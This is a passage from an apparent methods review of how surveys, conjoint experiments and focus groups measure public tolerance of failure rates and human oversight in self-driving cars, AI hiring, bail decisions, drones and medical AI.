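A regulator could describe a self-driving fleet as preventing 800 of every 1,000 road deaths, or as leaving 200 people dead. Experiments on other subjects suggest that people might respond differently to these equivalent descriptions. Physicians choose surgery more often when they see survival rates instead of death rates. In *Loss aversion, the endowment effect, and gain-loss framing shape preferences*, 601 people could learn up to three facts. Some chose between learning one fact for certain and a one-third chance of learning all three. Others chose between losing two facts for certain and a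 one-third chance of losing none. The options were equivalent, but more people gambled when they were described as losses. Neither result shows how much such wording would change the limit people set on road deaths.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* is closer to the subject but is a weaker test. In 2021, 406 people read six descriptions of self-driving cars and rated how likely they would be to use each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.56 after neutral descriptions, 0.43 after descriptions that stressed crashes, and 0.69 after descriptions that gave the benefits and compared the cars with human drivers. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, and the later ones added facts. Learning how often humans crash gives someone a reason to become more willing to use the car, so the final rise is not necessarily a framing effect.

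Relative figures usually sound more impressive than absolute ones. One example in Shariff's second study was a car that cuts a person's lifetime risk of dying in a crash from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200, which is a relative reduction of 50% but an absolute reduction of 0.08 percentage points. *Digital health tools and point solutions* gives a similar example. An app that lowers a blood sugar measure from 8.0% to 7.8% achieves twice the reduction of a rival that lowers it to 7.9%, so its maker can advertise a 100% improvement over the rival, even though the results differ by 0.1 percentage points.

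Statistically equivalent forecasts can leave different impressions. *High Chances and Close Margins* reports five studies in which people saw either the chance that one side would win or the expected margin of victory. Those who saw the chance were more confident that the favourite would win. By analogy, "a 95% chance that this car is safer than a human driver" might sound more reassuring than the expected difference in crash rates, even if both come from the same data.

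Numbers that appear before a question can also pull answers towards them, an effect called anchoring. In *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, people who first saw a high figure estimated the prevalence of food-borne disease at 20% on average, while those who saw a low figure estimated it at 9%. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* found significant anchoring on 14 of 17 estimation questions. Shariff's respondents saw examples such as 10% and 50% before they set the slider, and in the third study they rated their own driving just before they said how safe the car had to be. The examples or the self-rating could have acted as an anchor, but the study was not designed to test this.

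### Naming a price

Fathom, an organisation that wants independent experts to help oversee AI, polled Americans in spring 2026 on what they would give up for safer AI. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI. They then rated versions that included a trade-off, such as verifying AI systems "even if it slows innovation", and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

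Stating the downside made little difference. Fathom reports that 87% still considered accountability important even if it exposed companies to legal liability, and 86% still considered trust and verification important. But the same people seem to have rated both versions, so some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. The downsides were also vague or fell on someone else. Few respondents would expect to pay a company's legal bills, and "slows innovation" could mean a delay of a week or a decade.

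The forced choices divided people much more. Without any trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, until the risks were better understood. When the alternative was full American control over the country's own AI, respondents preferred international coordination by only 49% to 41%. The second question also introduced foreign governments, and a person could want a slowdown but distrust the countries that would have to join it, so the 34-point difference does not measure how many Americans gave up on safety when faced with a trade-off.

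A cost that people can imagine paying may have more effect. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* varied the description of an AI that diagnoses patients. Support fell clearly when the description said costs would double, slightly more than when it said the AI worked without a doctor. Saying costs would halve made no significant difference. A survey that mentions only savings might therefore find about the same support as one that doesn't mention money, while one that mentions an equally plausible expense would find less.

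Telling people the price of a lower failure rate gives them new information, so a resulting change in their answer is not strictly a framing effect. If they then accept a higher failure rate, their second answer is usually more useful. But the researcher chooses which costs to mention, and an organisation promoting a policy has an interest in that choice.

### Chances too small to picture

Presentation affects answers most when people estimate the risk of human extinction. People's estimates of a risk are different from the risk they would tolerate, but both depend on what people mean by a number such as 1%.

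The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates for the report announced in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, and the estimate for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

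The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. People may associate "1 in X" with rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes, or the examples may have anchored their answers. A cleaner test would show both groups the same examples, in percentages for one group and as "1 in X" for the other. By contrast, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and skilled forecasters in the tournament that accompanied the survey argued about these risks for four months without changing each other's views much.

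Campaigners and sceptics can accurately quote very different figures from the same survey, depending on which average they choose. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a mean of 26% for the population and a median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say exactly zero.

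Many people probably use 1% to mean "almost impossible". In an online survey of 395 Americans in 2018, 34% put the chance of extinction within 50 years at zero and 19% at 1%, but only 5% gave a figure in between. If respondents use 1% this way, a question about accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe, like the one in the Australian survey, may not measure how they react to a one-in-a-hundred chance.

The 2018 survey also asked some respondents to estimate the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that humans would "be wiped out", which sounds more violent. Their answers did not differ significantly. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans would agree with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 58% would support it, though the same respondents answered both versions. Vivid language may affect answers to these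 questions less than the format of the answer box does.

The median answer can vary widely between samples even when the question is identical. Spencer Greenberg ran several online studies of extinction risk in 2017 and asked two samples of more than 200 people the same question. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other. When about half of a sample chooses tiny numbers and the other half chooses 1% or more, a few extra people on one side can move the median from one cluster to the other.

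Fixed answer categories conceal disagreements within each category. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a talk that Soares gave at Harvard on the danger of advanced AI. The lowest of their seven categories was "under 5%", so people who thought the risk was 4% and people who thought it was one in a billion had to give the same answer. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, most did not change their answer and the mean rose by only about six percentage points, but the median rose from 50% to 70% because it moved to the next category.

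These figures are far above the 5% median in an earlier survey of AI researchers. However, the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was asked to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded". That assumption makes the future more dangerous, so part of the difference may be a reasonable response to it.

### What helps

The most reliable precaution is to split the sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. Pollsters already do this with the order of answers. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), half of the 1,036 respondents saw the options in reverse order. Combining the halves balances out any preference for the option listed first. For a question about tolerable risk, the researcher should also publish each half's results separately. If one wording produces a limit of one death in 10,000 and another produces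 one in 100,000, the range is more informative to a regulator than the average.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving a percentage together with a count, such as "5%, or five out of every 100 people", which can make the number easier to understand. For risks below 1%, it describes counts as more useful than decimals. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers see the larger number and think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. Readers could make this mistake with Liu's ladder of death rates. Stating every rung as deaths per 10 million people would have avoided it.

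Words can help explain numbers but should not replace them. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes a survey in which 23 intelligence officers attached different probabilities to the same common expressions. It also cites research in which combining words and numbers improved people's reasoning. Icon arrays are grids of symbols that show how many people a risk affects. They work well for five people in 100, but a risk of one in a million would need a million symbols. A picture can also introduce its own frame, as the graph of good and average drivers did in the British workshops.

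Comprehension checks at least reveal who has misunderstood. Vicente and Matute made students pass a practice round before the main task. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, participants positioned a self-driving car between two other vehicles and seemed willing to accept some extra risk to themselves for the sake of others. To check that this was deliberate, the researchers later asked 51 of them to find the position that was safest for themselves. They correctly put the car in the middle, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their earlier choices.

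Better understanding does not necessarily make people more lenient. In Shariff's third study, respondents still wanted the same high standard from self-driving cars after a mistaken belief was corrected. If researchers kept rewording the question until respondents accepted a lower standard, the result would reflect the researchers' view rather than the public's.

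## Conjoint surveys that trade failure rates against oversight

In a conjoint survey, people only have to choose between two systems, which they can do even if they can't name a tolerable failure rate. Marketing researchers first used the method for products, and political scientists now use it for candidates and policies.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used a conjoint survey to find out what applicants want from AI that screens job applications. They first chose six features and set the possible levels of each. Decision authority had three levels: the AI decides alone, the AI screens applicants before a human decides among those who pass, or the AI makes suggestions and a human decides. The error rate, the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, was 10%, 20% or 30%. The other four features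 were either available or not: a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation from the start for anyone who asks (an opt-out), a human review after a rejection (an appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

A computer then drew the levels for two systems at random and showed them side by side in a table. Respondents chose the system they would prefer to be evaluated by and rated each one on a five-point scale from unacceptable to acceptable. Each of the 1,919 respondents, all Americans looking for work, did this eight times, producing 15,352 choices.

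Because the features of each system were drawn at random, systems that allowed an appeal were otherwise no better, on average, than systems that didn't. So if people chose them more often, the appeal must be the reason.

### From choices to effects

To estimate the effects, the researcher gives each system in each pair its own row of data and fits a linear regression:

*y* = *a* + *b*₁(human decides after AI suggestions) + *b*₂(human decides after AI screening) + *b*₃(error rate) + *b*₄(appeal) + *b*₅(opt-out) + *b*₆(explanation) + *b*₇(audit) + *e*

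Here *y* is 1 if the respondent chose the system and 0 if not. The error rate is in percentage points, every other bracket is 1 if the system has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and *e* is the part of the choice that the features don't explain. Each *b* is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes from a reference level to another. The average is over all respondents and all the combinations of other features that they saw.

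The first column of figures below gives the effects that Wang and colleagues found. The second divides each effect by the effect of one percentage point of error.

| Change to the system | Effect on probability of choice | Cut in error rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 | 20 points |
| A human decides (both versions pooled) | 0.272 | 19 points |
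| Appeal | 0.156 | 11 points |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 9 points |
| Explanation | 0.128 | 9 points |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | 5 points |

Wang and colleagues warn that the effects share a scale but are not marginal rates of substitution, which are the amounts of one thing that a person would give up for another. The last column therefore does not show that applicants would accept 19 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified people to have a human make the decision.

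An AMCE can mislead because it averages over people who may want different things. Suppose half of the applicants always choose the system with a human, whatever its error rate, and the other half always choose the system with fewer errors. With the levels in this experiment, the effect of a human would be 0.25 and the effect of cutting errors from 30% to 10% would be 0.33, so a human would appear to be worth 15 percentage points of error. But none of the applicants values a human at that amount. Half would accept any increase in errors on offer to have a human, and the other half would accept none.

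Real applicants were probably less divided than this. About 77% of them chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, and choices varied between applicants only slightly more than if everyone had valued a human equally. But eight choices per person are too few to tell much about any individual's preferences.

### Estimating a rate of exchange

Economists who want the trade-off itself usually start from a random-utility model. It assumes that each system has a value, or utility, to the person choosing, and that the person picks the system with the higher utility. With only three features, the utility would be

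*U* = *β*ₕ*H* + *β*ₐ*A* − *β*ₑ*E* + *ε*

where *H* is 1 if a human decides, *A* is 1 if there is an appeal, *E* is the error rate, and *ε* covers everything else that sways the choice. If *V* is the utility without *ε*, the common logit version of the model gives the probability of choosing system 1 over system 2 as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*₁ − *V*₂))

Adding a human raises *V* by *β*ₕ, and *x* more points of error lower it by *β*ₑ*x*. These effects cancel out when *x* = *β*ₕ/*β*ₑ, so this ratio is the rate of exchange between error and human oversight. If *β*ₕ were 1.2 and *β*ₑ were 0.06, adding a human would offset 20 more points of error.

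This simple version still gives everyone the same coefficients, so it would also have produced a misleading figure for the divided applicants above. A mixed logit model lets the coefficients vary from person to person and estimates how widely they are spread. It can also allow them to be correlated, for instance if people who care about explanations also tend to care about appeals. But the researcher has to assume a shape for the spread, such as a bell curve, and a wrong assumption can distort the result.

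*Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a conjoint experiment with 2,211 British adults. Respondents imagine a council choosing between two programs that help social workers decide which reports about children to investigate. In this scenario, social workers without a program miss 10 children at risk out of every 100 referred and wrongly pursue another 10 cases. Each program prevents between 0 and 10 mistakes of each kind. The programs also differ in how much the public can find out about them, how well they explain each prediction, and whether social workers must actively override them. The analysis would show how many extra mistakes people would tolerate for each safeguard, and how much they disagree. Data collection was due to end in August 2025, but the registry entry, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's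 Social Care* (2025), lists no results.

The design also repeats the first pair as the seventh and last, with the two sides swapped, a consistency check that more conjoint surveys could use. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites work by Clayton and colleagues in which only about 80% of people choose consistently when they see the same pair twice. If the other 20% reflects random slips, people pick the option they like less about 11% of the time, and every AMCE comes out roughly a fifth too small. The ratios between AMCEs would not change, as long as slips are equally common for all pairs.

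### Appeals and the errors they correct

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why applicants value safeguards. If an appeal matters because it reverses mistakes, its value should grow as mistakes become more common. But its value need not depend on the error rate if people value it partly as a sign of respect or because they want some say in the decision.

A test that finds no significant growth can't separate these explanations, because a small or noisy study would also find none. The researchers therefore ran equivalence tests. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in a feature's effect between error rates of 10% and 30% would be too small to matter. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay within that bound.

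| Feature | Change in effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 |
| A human decides | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |

The appeal, the opt-out and the audit all passed. The result is convincing for the appeal. If people valued an appeal only for correcting mistakes, tripling the number of wrongful rejections should have raised its effect from 0.15 to about 0.45, but the data rule out a rise of much more than 0.02. The evidence on the audit is weaker because its effect started at only 0.066 and the interval allows for growth of about half.

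The effect of human involvement varied with the system's error rate, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people wanted humans there to correct errors. The effect was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20%, and 0.239 at 30%. Taken at face value, people cared slightly less about having a human involved when the system made the most mistakes.

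Wang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because the result depends on the scale. Their published averages imply that human involvement raised the chance of choosing a system from about 45% to 74% at the lowest error rate, and from about 20% to 44% at the highest. The second rise is smaller in percentage points, but the two are nearly the same in odds, which increased by a factor of about 3.4 at the lowest error rate and 3.1 at the highest. The logit model, which works in odds, shows no significant change. The safest reading is that human involvement did not become more valuable as errors rose.

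Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Applicants slightly preferred a human who decides after AI suggestions to one who decides after AI screening, by 0.030. This preference did not grow with the error rate. It should have if people were thinking about catching mistakes, because only the first kind of human sees the applications that the AI would have rejected.

Applicants may still care whether an appeal works, since the table showed only that a review was available, not how often it succeeded or how long it took. Some may have doubted that reviewers could cope with a system that made so many mistakes, which would have cancelled out any extra value. Others may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The experiment also included no system with an error rate near zero, where an appeal would have almost nothing to correct.

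Even so, a regulator who lowered the permitted error rate but dropped the right of appeal in return would take away something applicants seem to want at every error rate tested. An audit would be a poor replacement, since applicants valued it less than half as much as an appeal.

### Human and algorithmic judges

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked 9,030 Americans about decisions affecting other people. Some respondents considered who should decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial, and others considered who should approve bank loans. Each decision-maker had three error rates: the rate of crime or loan default among people it released or lent to, the rate at which it wrongly jailed or refused white people, and the same rate for members of minorities. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers.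 Depending on the respondent's group, each pair had two humans, two algorithms, or one of each.

When people chose between a human and an algorithm, they picked the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail decisions and 4.3 for loan decisions, although the two performed equally well on average. Better performance by the algorithm could offset this preference. For bail, people were equally likely to choose either one when the crime rate under the algorithm was 8 points lower than under the human.

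In these comparisons, an extra percentage point of error counted almost equally against a human and an algorithm, so an algorithm needed a roughly constant lead in points to offset the preference for humans. Liu and colleagues instead calculated a ratio for self-driving cars, under which the gap would shrink as the human error rate fell. If a regulator wrote "8 points better" into a rule, an algorithm would need a negative error rate wherever human judges already erred less than 8% of the time.

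Respondents also differed in ways the average does not show. Around a third believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at preventing crime or defaults in real life, and these people chose the algorithm more often than the human. Republicans favoured the human judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. People agreed much more about which aspects of performance matter, with nearly every group examined caring most about the crime or default rate and least about whether wrongful decisions fell equally on white people and minorities.

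That last result conflicts with what the same people said when asked directly. About a quarter named equal treatment of the two groups as their top priority, more than named a low rate of wrongful decisions. In their choices, however, eliminating a 20-point gap between the groups counted for about as much as cutting both groups' rates by 3 points. Respondents may have felt they ought to endorse fairness, or they may support it only until it means giving up something else. But the table never displayed the gap, so they had to subtract one rate from the other. People who took longer over the survey gave fairness no more weight, which is some evidence against carelessness, but it doesn't show how respondents would have chosen if the gap had had its own row.

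### The range on offer

The two halves of Bansak and Paulson's experiment also show why an exchange rate may not carry over from one survey to another. Error rates ran from 10% to 50% for bail but only from 0% to 10% for loans. Multiplying the effect of one percentage point by the width of the range gives the following:

| Fall in probability of choice | Bail, per point | Bail, over 40 points | Loans, per point | Loans, over 10 points |
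|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 0.011 | 0.44 | 0.043 | 0.43 |
| Wrongful decisions, minorities | 0.008 | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| Wrongful decisions, white people | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

A percentage point of loan defaults appears to matter four times as much to respondents as a percentage point of crime, which would be a strange priority. But the effects over the full range shown for each rate are almost identical. Respondents seem to have judged each figure by whether it was high or low among the figures they saw, much as Shariff's respondents seem to have marked a position on a slider. The similar effects could be a coincidence, since crimes and defaults are different harms. A proper test would give two randomly assigned groups the same scenario with different ranges.

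If the explanation is right, the hiring experiment's figure of 19 points of error is due in large part to the researchers' choice of 10%, 20% and 30% as the error rates. With rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, a human might have appeared to be worth about 2 points.

The choice of levels can even reverse a ranking. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash, where an AI would examine a photograph and suggest a diagnosis. Respondents chose one visit from each of six pairs. A clinician's presence raised the probability of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, each raised it by 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital raised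 it by 7.8 points.

Performance had larger effects, and Bracic and colleagues conclude that it mattered most. Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner, one that matched a general practitioner gained 0.191, one that matched a specialist 0.248, and one that beat a specialist 0.325.

But the comparison starts from an AI that is worse than an ordinary doctor, which a regulator might never allow. Among systems at least as good as a general practitioner, the largest possible improvement in performance is worth 0.134 (0.325 − 0.191), which is less than the value of a clinician. A regulator deciding whether clinics may use an excellent AI without a clinician should therefore not conclude from this experiment that patients would happily give up the clinician.

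Such differences may explain why earlier experiments disagree. Bogiatzis-Gibbons reports that accuracy had the largest effect in Horvath and colleagues' experiment on visas and parking permits, and citizens' juries on medical diagnosis also put accuracy first. Ploug and colleagues found that human involvement and explanations mattered more than accuracy in medicine, but they described accuracy only in phrases such as "somewhat better", which may have made it easier to ignore. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, regulatory approval raised people's intention to use an AI device slightly more than high performance or oversight by a health professional did, but the three estimates are too imprecise to rank.

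### Armed drones

A survey experiment on military drones suggests that support can jump as safety improves, whereas all of these models assume that it rises gradually. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to strike an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could use a drone whose human pilot picks the target, or an autonomous one that picks its own. Each respondent chose once, and the researchers randomly varied what respondents were told about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

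Only 7% of respondents preferred the autonomous drone when they saw no risk figures. Support rose to roughly 13% when they read that the two drones were equally risky, a doubling of the odds. It rose to roughly 61% when the piloted drone was modestly riskier, a further tenfold increase in the odds. A larger difference in risk brought support to roughly 66%, which was not a significant further gain. The last three percentages are converted from odds.

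Most people therefore required only that the autonomous weapon be safer than a human, not several times safer. About a third refused it even when it was much safer, so no single exchange rate between errors and human control describes both groups.

Part of the initial aversion came from assumptions about accuracy. When the researchers asked 300 other Americans to guess the risks, the average guess was 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. This helps to explain why stating that the risks were equal doubled the odds. A survey on human control that leaves out the error rate therefore partly measures what people imagine that rate to be. Still, people who guessed that the risks were about equal usually preferred the piloted drone, so accuracy was not their only concern.

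Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This made no significant difference, although most people in a further survey thought it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. This result contrasts with the effect of the appeal in the hiring experiment, but a rejected applicant can use an appeal, whereas punishing an officer does not help the villagers. The respondents were also neither officers nor villagers themselves.

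In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, though overall support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

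### Averages and majorities

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik showed in 2022 that a positive AMCE does not prove that most people want a feature, because the measure combines how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 40% of applicants always choose the system with a human, and the other 60% slightly prefer the AI on its own but act on that preference only when two systems are otherwise identical. In the hiring experiment, the AMCE of including a human would then be about +0.19, even though most applicants prefer the AI on its own.

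Bansak and colleagues replied that the AMCE correctly measures a different quantity, the effect of a feature on the share of choices an option wins. Both sides are right about the arithmetic, and the better measure depends on the decision. An employer trying to attract applicants cares about the share of choices, while a legislator who wants to know whether most people would vote for a rule needs to know how many support and oppose it.

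A large enough AMCE can also settle the second question. Even an applicant who always chose the system with a human would have an individual effect of only 0.5, because in many pairs both systems have a human or neither does. For the average to reach 0.272, at least 54% of the sample must have leaned towards a human. The same calculation for the appeal gives a minimum of only 31%. The true figure is surely higher, since few people would object to an appeal, but the AMCE alone doesn't prove it.

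### When both options are bad

A more serious limitation for anyone setting a safety threshold is that forced choices, like the Australian question about delaying AI, show which option people prefer but not whether they find either acceptable. An applicant who picks a 20% error rate over 30% may find both unacceptable, and participants in the drone experiment had no option to call off the strike.

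Ratings help, because respondents can give both options a low score. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) reports how many people gave positive ratings to human and automated decision-makers in four settings:

| Decision | Human acceptable | Automated system acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
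| Insurance | 49% | 48% |

A forced choice would probably have shown a preference for humans in both sentencing and hiring. The ratings show that three-quarters of people accept a human decision about a job, while fewer than half accept either kind of decision about prison.

Ratings can also show that people would accept an option they did not choose. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or technology firms, and was either national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap on either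 of the other features. The preference for safety was weaker in India, and in China it was not statistically significant.

Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so the public wouldn't necessarily reject a law designed to promote innovation. People seem to want regulation of some kind more than they want any particular version. The experiment can't show how much safety they would trade for innovation, because it described both without numbers.

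Wang and colleagues used their ratings mainly to check the choices, and both gave nearly the same order of features. This makes it less likely that the forced choice distorted the ranking. However, the matching order does not show the error rate at which respondents stop finding a system acceptable.

Another remedy is to let respondents refuse both options. Taylor, Exley and colleagues (2024), in *Public valuations of managing compromised molars*, did this in a survey on children's dental care, where people could choose no treatment at all. In a survey about AI hiring, the third option could be to keep the employer's present method. If that option has a utility of zero and an AI system that never made mistakes would have a utility of *c*, then people would prefer the AI to the present method as long as *c* + *β*ₕ*H* − *β*ₑ*E* is above zero. The highest error rate they would tolerate is therefore

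*E*\* = (*c* + *β*ₕ*H*) / *β*ₑ

With made-up values of 0.6 for *c*, 1.2 for *β*ₕ and 0.06 for *β*ₑ, people would tolerate a 10% error rate from an AI that decides alone and 30% from one with a human in charge. This gives a separate limit for each oversight arrangement, which is close to what a regulator needs. The result would depend heavily on how the survey described the present method. If it gave an error rate for the AI but not for the human recruiters, respondents would have to guess the missing figure, as they did with the piloted drone.

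## Focus groups and the influence of the moderator

A conjoint survey can measure only the trade-offs its designers include. If people's main worry about driverless taxis is that operators will lower their safety standards a few years after launch, a survey comparing crash rates and appeal rights won't reveal it. A focus group might, because researchers can study the conditions people attach to their answers and the words they use.

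### Running a group

Researchers first identify whose views might differ, then recruit a few people of each kind, because variety matters more than matching the population. A typical group has six to ten members. If eight people meet for 90 minutes and the moderator talks for 15 of them, each participant has about nine minutes to speak, compared with five in a group of 15. Researchers usually hold several groups and stop when new ones produce few new arguments.

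The moderator, also called a facilitator, works from a topic guide that lists open questions in order, with rough timings. In a group on AI agents that can spend a user's money, the moderator might begin by asking about people's experience of automated systems, then describe an agent that books the wrong flight and ask who should pay. The moderator would then change one detail, such as whether the user had approved the purchase. News stories, videos and cards give people something concrete to react to. A question about a tolerable error rate is best asked late, because an early figure could anchor the rest of the discussion.

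Afterwards, researchers transcribe the recording and code it, which means labelling each remark with its themes, such as blame or human control. Two people usually code part of the transcript separately and compare results. Suppose that each of them finds "blame" in 10 of 100 remarks, but they agree on only six. They also agree on the 86 remarks that neither marked, so their total agreement is 92%. That sounds excellent, but two coders who scattered their ten labels at random would agree 82% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

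*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

The coders therefore achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement over chance. Counting labels is also risky because one talkative participant can bring up blame a dozen times.

### What people said about driverless vehicles

The Department for Transport's consultants held two workshops in each of three places, one for drivers and one for non-drivers, with 11 to 15 people in each workshop. The workshops were larger than ordinary focus groups and involved more teaching, but the discussions provided the same kind of evidence. Rural non-drivers, who are among the people a driverless taxi might help most, were the hardest to recruit, partly because the journey to the venue in Norwich put them off.

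Participants rarely argued about how many crashes would be tolerable. They thought figures on deaths and serious injuries were useful, but drivers and non-drivers in Leicester said these figures alone could not show whether someone drove carefully and competently. Some rural drivers said that automated vehicles should "make no mistakes", but acknowledged that some risk would remain while the vehicles shared the road with people. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the first remark, as a demand for zero crashes.

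People had much more to say about who would check the vehicles. When a survey after the workshops asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, such as collision data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Many distrusted information from manufacturers. One driver in Leicester expected companies to make an excellent start and then let standards slip. Rural non-drivers wanted a review of the whole system whenever a fault was found, and some participants wanted a human operator who could step in.

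Participants also discussed blame and redress, and drivers in Leicester asked what would happen after an accident. Participants seldom accepted any excuse for a hypothetical road incident, saying that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. But someone in the Leicester non-drivers' group argued that automated cars deserve the same leniency as human drivers, who aren't all banned after one accident. Participants also expected to demand less proof once the vehicles were familiar, much as they now trust aeroplanes without studying the data. A risk limit based on what people say before launch may therefore be stricter than the one they would choose later.

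The discussions also showed problems with the official vocabulary. Rural drivers connected "careful" with attitude and "competent" with knowledge of the rules, and some preferred "safe" to "careful" because it seemed easier to measure. Others wanted to add "considerate", or thought that the phrase ignored experience. The earlier British *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, on connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs), made vocabulary its first research question. Participants attended an evening introduction, a full day that included experience of a vehicle, and a half-day on barriers and solutions. Another government project, the *Great self driving exploration*, reported separately on rural Alnwick, urban Manchester and the town of Taunton. A survey writer could use such work to choose questions that people understand and include conditions that matter to them. Such work also addresses the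 complaint of Kieslich and colleagues that a score on a risk scale doesn't show what people are worried about.

### Why a workshop cannot give a national percentage

In surveys taken before and after the driving workshops, the share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% (33 of 87) to 73% (61 of 84). The number who were unsure fell from 39 to 14, while the number who said no fell only from 15 to 9. The workshops seem mainly to have persuaded people who had been unsure.

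It would be wrong to conclude that 73% of Britons support the benchmark. The researchers did not draw a random sample, and most Britons have not spent an afternoon discussing the question with experts. Even a random sample would give a less precise result than its size suggests, because people in the same room influence one another. If *n* people meet in groups of *m*, and a share *ρ* of the variation in their answers lies between groups, they provide about as much information as

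*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

people who answered separately. For 84 people in groups of 14, with *ρ* at 0.2, this comes to 23. The margin of error on the 73% would be about 18 percentage points either way, compared with 10 if they had all answered alone. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but any influence within groups makes the margin wider.

Many small groups are better in this respect than a few large ones. *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes 36 workshops on AI in public services, held in 2025 with 280 people. On the same assumption, those 280 people provide as much information as 119 people asked separately. That is five times as much as the driving workshops provided, from just over three times as many people.

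Nesta randomly assigned its participants to meet online or in person, with the same guide and the same core team of facilitators. Attitudes to AI in public services, measured by questions on comfort, trust, benefits, knowledge and influence, became an average of 0.39 points more favourable on a five-point scale. Nesta, which sells workshops on the online platform it tested, found no significant difference between the two formats, though people enjoyed meeting in person slightly more. The comparison is useful evidence about video calls, but it can't explain why attitudes became more favourable, because any bias towards AI in the materials or facilitation would have affected both formats equally.

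### How a moderator could change the answer

To find out what a moderator contributed, a researcher would need to know what the same people would have said with a different one. No group can hold its first discussion twice, so the researcher has to assign moderators, or styles of moderating, to many groups at random and compare the results. A moderator could influence a discussion about driverless taxis in at least six ways:

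| What the moderator does | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Chooses the prompts | A video of a near miss makes crashes seem more likely than a video of a smooth trip would |
| Decides who speaks first | A taxi driver starts with lost jobs, and the others never get round to safety |
| Probes some answers more than others | People who refuse to ride have to justify themselves, while people who would ride do not |
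| Reacts | A nod suggests that there is a right answer |
| Corrects facts | An overestimate of crashes gets a correction, but an underestimate passes |
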